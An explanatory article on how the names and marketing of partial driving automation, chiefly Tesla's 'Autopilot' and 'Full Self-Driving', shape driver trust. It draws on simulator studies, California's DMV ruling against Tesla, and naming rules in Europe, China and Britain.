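A German simulator study of Level 3 driving by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), which Singer and Jenness summarise, provides stronger evidence that descriptions affect safety. Drivers whose introduction had encouraged them to trust the system looked away more, responded more slowly to an urgent handover and were more likely to crash.

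Modest branding didn't put people off in the American experiment. Both groups had the system on for 92% to 93% of the drive and rated its performance about equally. A carmaker might reply that the researchers had asked participants to use the system and that nobody had to pay for it.

### The makers' defence

Makers argue that nobody relies on the name alone, because buyers also get a manual, on-screen warnings and terms to accept. Tesla told a California court that nobody could buy or use its features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous", as the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) reports. In 2016, after German officials criticised the name "Autopilot", Tesla published an online survey of 675 German owners. Tesla said that 98% understood what the system did and its limits, according to Fortune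 (2016).

The 98% is plausible, at least as a measure of whether owners knew that they had to stay in control. In the American experiment, 88 of the 90 participants, also 98%, knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at all times. But before the drive, the "AutonoDrive" group was significantly more confident than the other group that the car would avoid a collision in each of eight scenarios. One scenario was a car alongside moving into their lane, which all the training materials had explicitly said the system could not respond to.

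So drivers can learn from a warning that they are responsible and still be wrong about when they need to step in. Someone who accepts that she is responsible, but thinks the car will brake for a worker standing in the road, has less reason to brake early. Nearly all the drivers who crashed on the Gothenburg test track had been told to supervise but expected the car to act.

Drivers also forget what they have read. Singer and Jenness describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) in which 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control. They tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training if they never encountered them on the road. The problem is worse with a more capable system, because its driver encounters the limitations less often.

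Salespeople cannot reliably replace the manual. Researchers who interviewed staff selling six brands around Boston found that many gave inadequate or inaccurate information about safety-critical systems. Even good instruction can make drivers less ready to take over. Singer and Jenness gave some participants a written guide, some a video and some a demonstration on the road. Those who had the demonstration found it the most useful, but they kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% after the guide and 49% after the video. They were also the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds. Watching the system work may have taught them to trust it.

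Dashboard information has similar weaknesses. The IIHS explained the icons in a 2017 Mercedes E-Class to half of a group of 80 people, then showed everyone videos filmed from the driver's seat. Most people in both halves struggled to understand what was happening when the car had not yet detected a vehicle ahead because that vehicle was out of range. The explanation helped people notice that lane centring had become inactive, though they often couldn't say why. Mercedes called that Level 2 system Drive Pilot, and later gave the same name to its Level 3 system.

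Disclosures therefore have some value, but a signature or ticked box proves only that the driver has seen them. In a quiz before first use, like the one Tesla owners in Europe reportedly take, questions about how the car responds to a stopped vehicle or a closed lane would be more useful than questions about who is responsible.

### California's case against Tesla

A 2022 California law bars makers and dealers from naming or describing partial automation in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. It also requires them to give buyers a notice of what the system can and can't do. The best-known case concerns Tesla advertising that began before the law, in May 2021. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement on Tesla's website that the company had designed the system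 to complete journeys of any length without the driver having to do anything.

Tesla made three arguments besides pointing to its disclosures. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla claimed a constitutional right to free speech and said the DMV had implicitly approved the names by tolerating them since 2014 and 2016. Tesla's lawyers also argued that "capability" meant what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). On that reading, the name is a promise about a later version of the product. A buyer may want such a promise, but a driver is given the same name and has to know what her car can do today.

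An administrative judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in the state for 30 days each. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) records that the department adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. By then, Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

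Tesla complied, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that there would be no suspension. Carscoops (2026) reports that Tesla had dropped both the Autopilot name and the feature in the United States and Canada. Four days before the confirmation, however, Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling and regain the right to use both names.

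The case shows how slowly such rules can work. Nearly five years passed between the start of the advertising and the end of "Autopilot", and Tesla never had to stop sales. The DMV also accepted the addition of one word, "Supervised", as enough to correct "Full Self-Driving". The naming studies are older than that wording, so they don't show whether buyers give more weight to "Supervised" or to "Full".

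Private lawsuits face a further obstacle because buyers may not be able to sue as a group. In October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action by Tesla buyers because there was no proof that they had all seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website (Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The ruling doesn't make the statement true, but few people will sue individually over the price of an option, so most enforcement falls to public authorities.

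### Rules elsewhere

Under UNECE Regulation 171, makers must explain a system's capabilities and limits free of charge, in language that a non-technical reader can understand. Their material for consumers, including videos and websites, must not mislead about these or about the level of automation. An approval authority could plausibly object to "Level 2++" on that ground. For marketing in general, the regulation's introduction only advises makers to avoid terms that national authorities have judged misleading, so a term may be acceptable in one country and not in another.

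Germany objected early to the name "Autopilot". In October 2016 its transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, asked Tesla to stop advertising with it because it might suggest that drivers needn't pay attention (Fortune (2016)). In July 2020 a Munich court ruled, in a case brought by an association that fights unfair competition, that Tesla's advertising of "Autopilot" and of its cars' potential for autonomous driving was misleading. That was a first-instance judgment, and Tesla was still using the name "Full Self-Driving" in Germany in 2026.

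China acted faster. At a meeting with carmakers in April 2025, after the fatal Xiaomi crash, its industry ministry also told them not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. Tesla had originally called its most capable package there "FSD Intelligent Assisted Driving", then removed "FSD", and in May 2026 settled on "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Electrek (2026). Tesla still promises in its description of the package that the cars will one day handle most driving tasks with minimal intervention.

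Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve particular terms for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. It also provides for an offence of marketing that is likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself without supervision. The offence matters because a company can easily get round a list of forbidden words by inventing a new one.

### Does a new name change how people drive?

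On 6 October 2026 Germany's transport ministry said the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" could mislead, because the system doesn't take over the whole driving task. Tesla had itself proposed "Tesla Assisted Driving" during talks in September, according to UA.News' *Tesla renames Full Self-Driving in Europe after German objections*, and the name change was part of the deal that won Germany's support for approval across the EU. Tesla kept the old name in the United States. It intends to drop "Supervised" once the cars no longer need supervision, according to Daily Sabah's *Tesla renames FSD to 'Assisted Driving' in Europe after criticism*.

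The new name describes the driver's role correctly but is less informative about what the car can do. In countries that haven't approved the full system, Tesla sells "Tesla Assisted Driving Basic", which offers adaptive cruise control, automatic lane changes and help with parking. If a driver used to one version borrows a car with the other, only the word "Basic" alerts her to the large difference in capability.

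Tesla also left most of its advertising unchanged. Its new German page still told customers that the car could take them "almost anywhere" under their active supervision and with minimal intervention, and repeated Tesla's claim of sevenfold safety. The experiment with invented names paired the modest name with modest materials. European buyers see the modest name with much the same claims as before, so it will probably have a smaller effect on them.

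The effect of the cautious materials may also wear off. In the American experiment, the two groups differed on all eight collision scenarios before a smooth drive of about half an hour, but on only three afterwards. The gap narrowed because the "DriveAssist" drivers became more confident in five of the eight scenarios, while the "AutonoDrive" drivers' answers didn't change significantly. The share of "DriveAssist" drivers who wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight bend if they had set the speed too high rose from 27% to 62%.

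An earlier experiment, which Singer and Jenness also summarise, had a more encouraging result. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control: an accurate one, one that left out possible problems, or one that added problems that didn't exist. Over three simulator drives in six weeks, the groups' beliefs became more accurate. People whose description left out the problems ended up trusting the system least.

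The most likely explanation for the difference is that drivers learn a system has been oversold only if they encounter its problems. If it fails often, its owners are soon disappointed, which gives its maker a commercial reason to describe it honestly. If it seldom fails, its owners see nothing to contradict the inflated name, and a modest name starts to seem like an understatement.

Tesla could measure how a name affects its own customers. When it earlier renamed its whole range in China, the functions stayed the same, according to Teslarati. Comparing how often the cars warned their drivers before and after that date would nearly isolate the name's effect, particularly if Tesla separated new buyers from existing owners. A comparison in Europe would isolate it less well, because Tesla also changed the speed settings and the timing of the warnings within about six weeks of introducing the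 new name.
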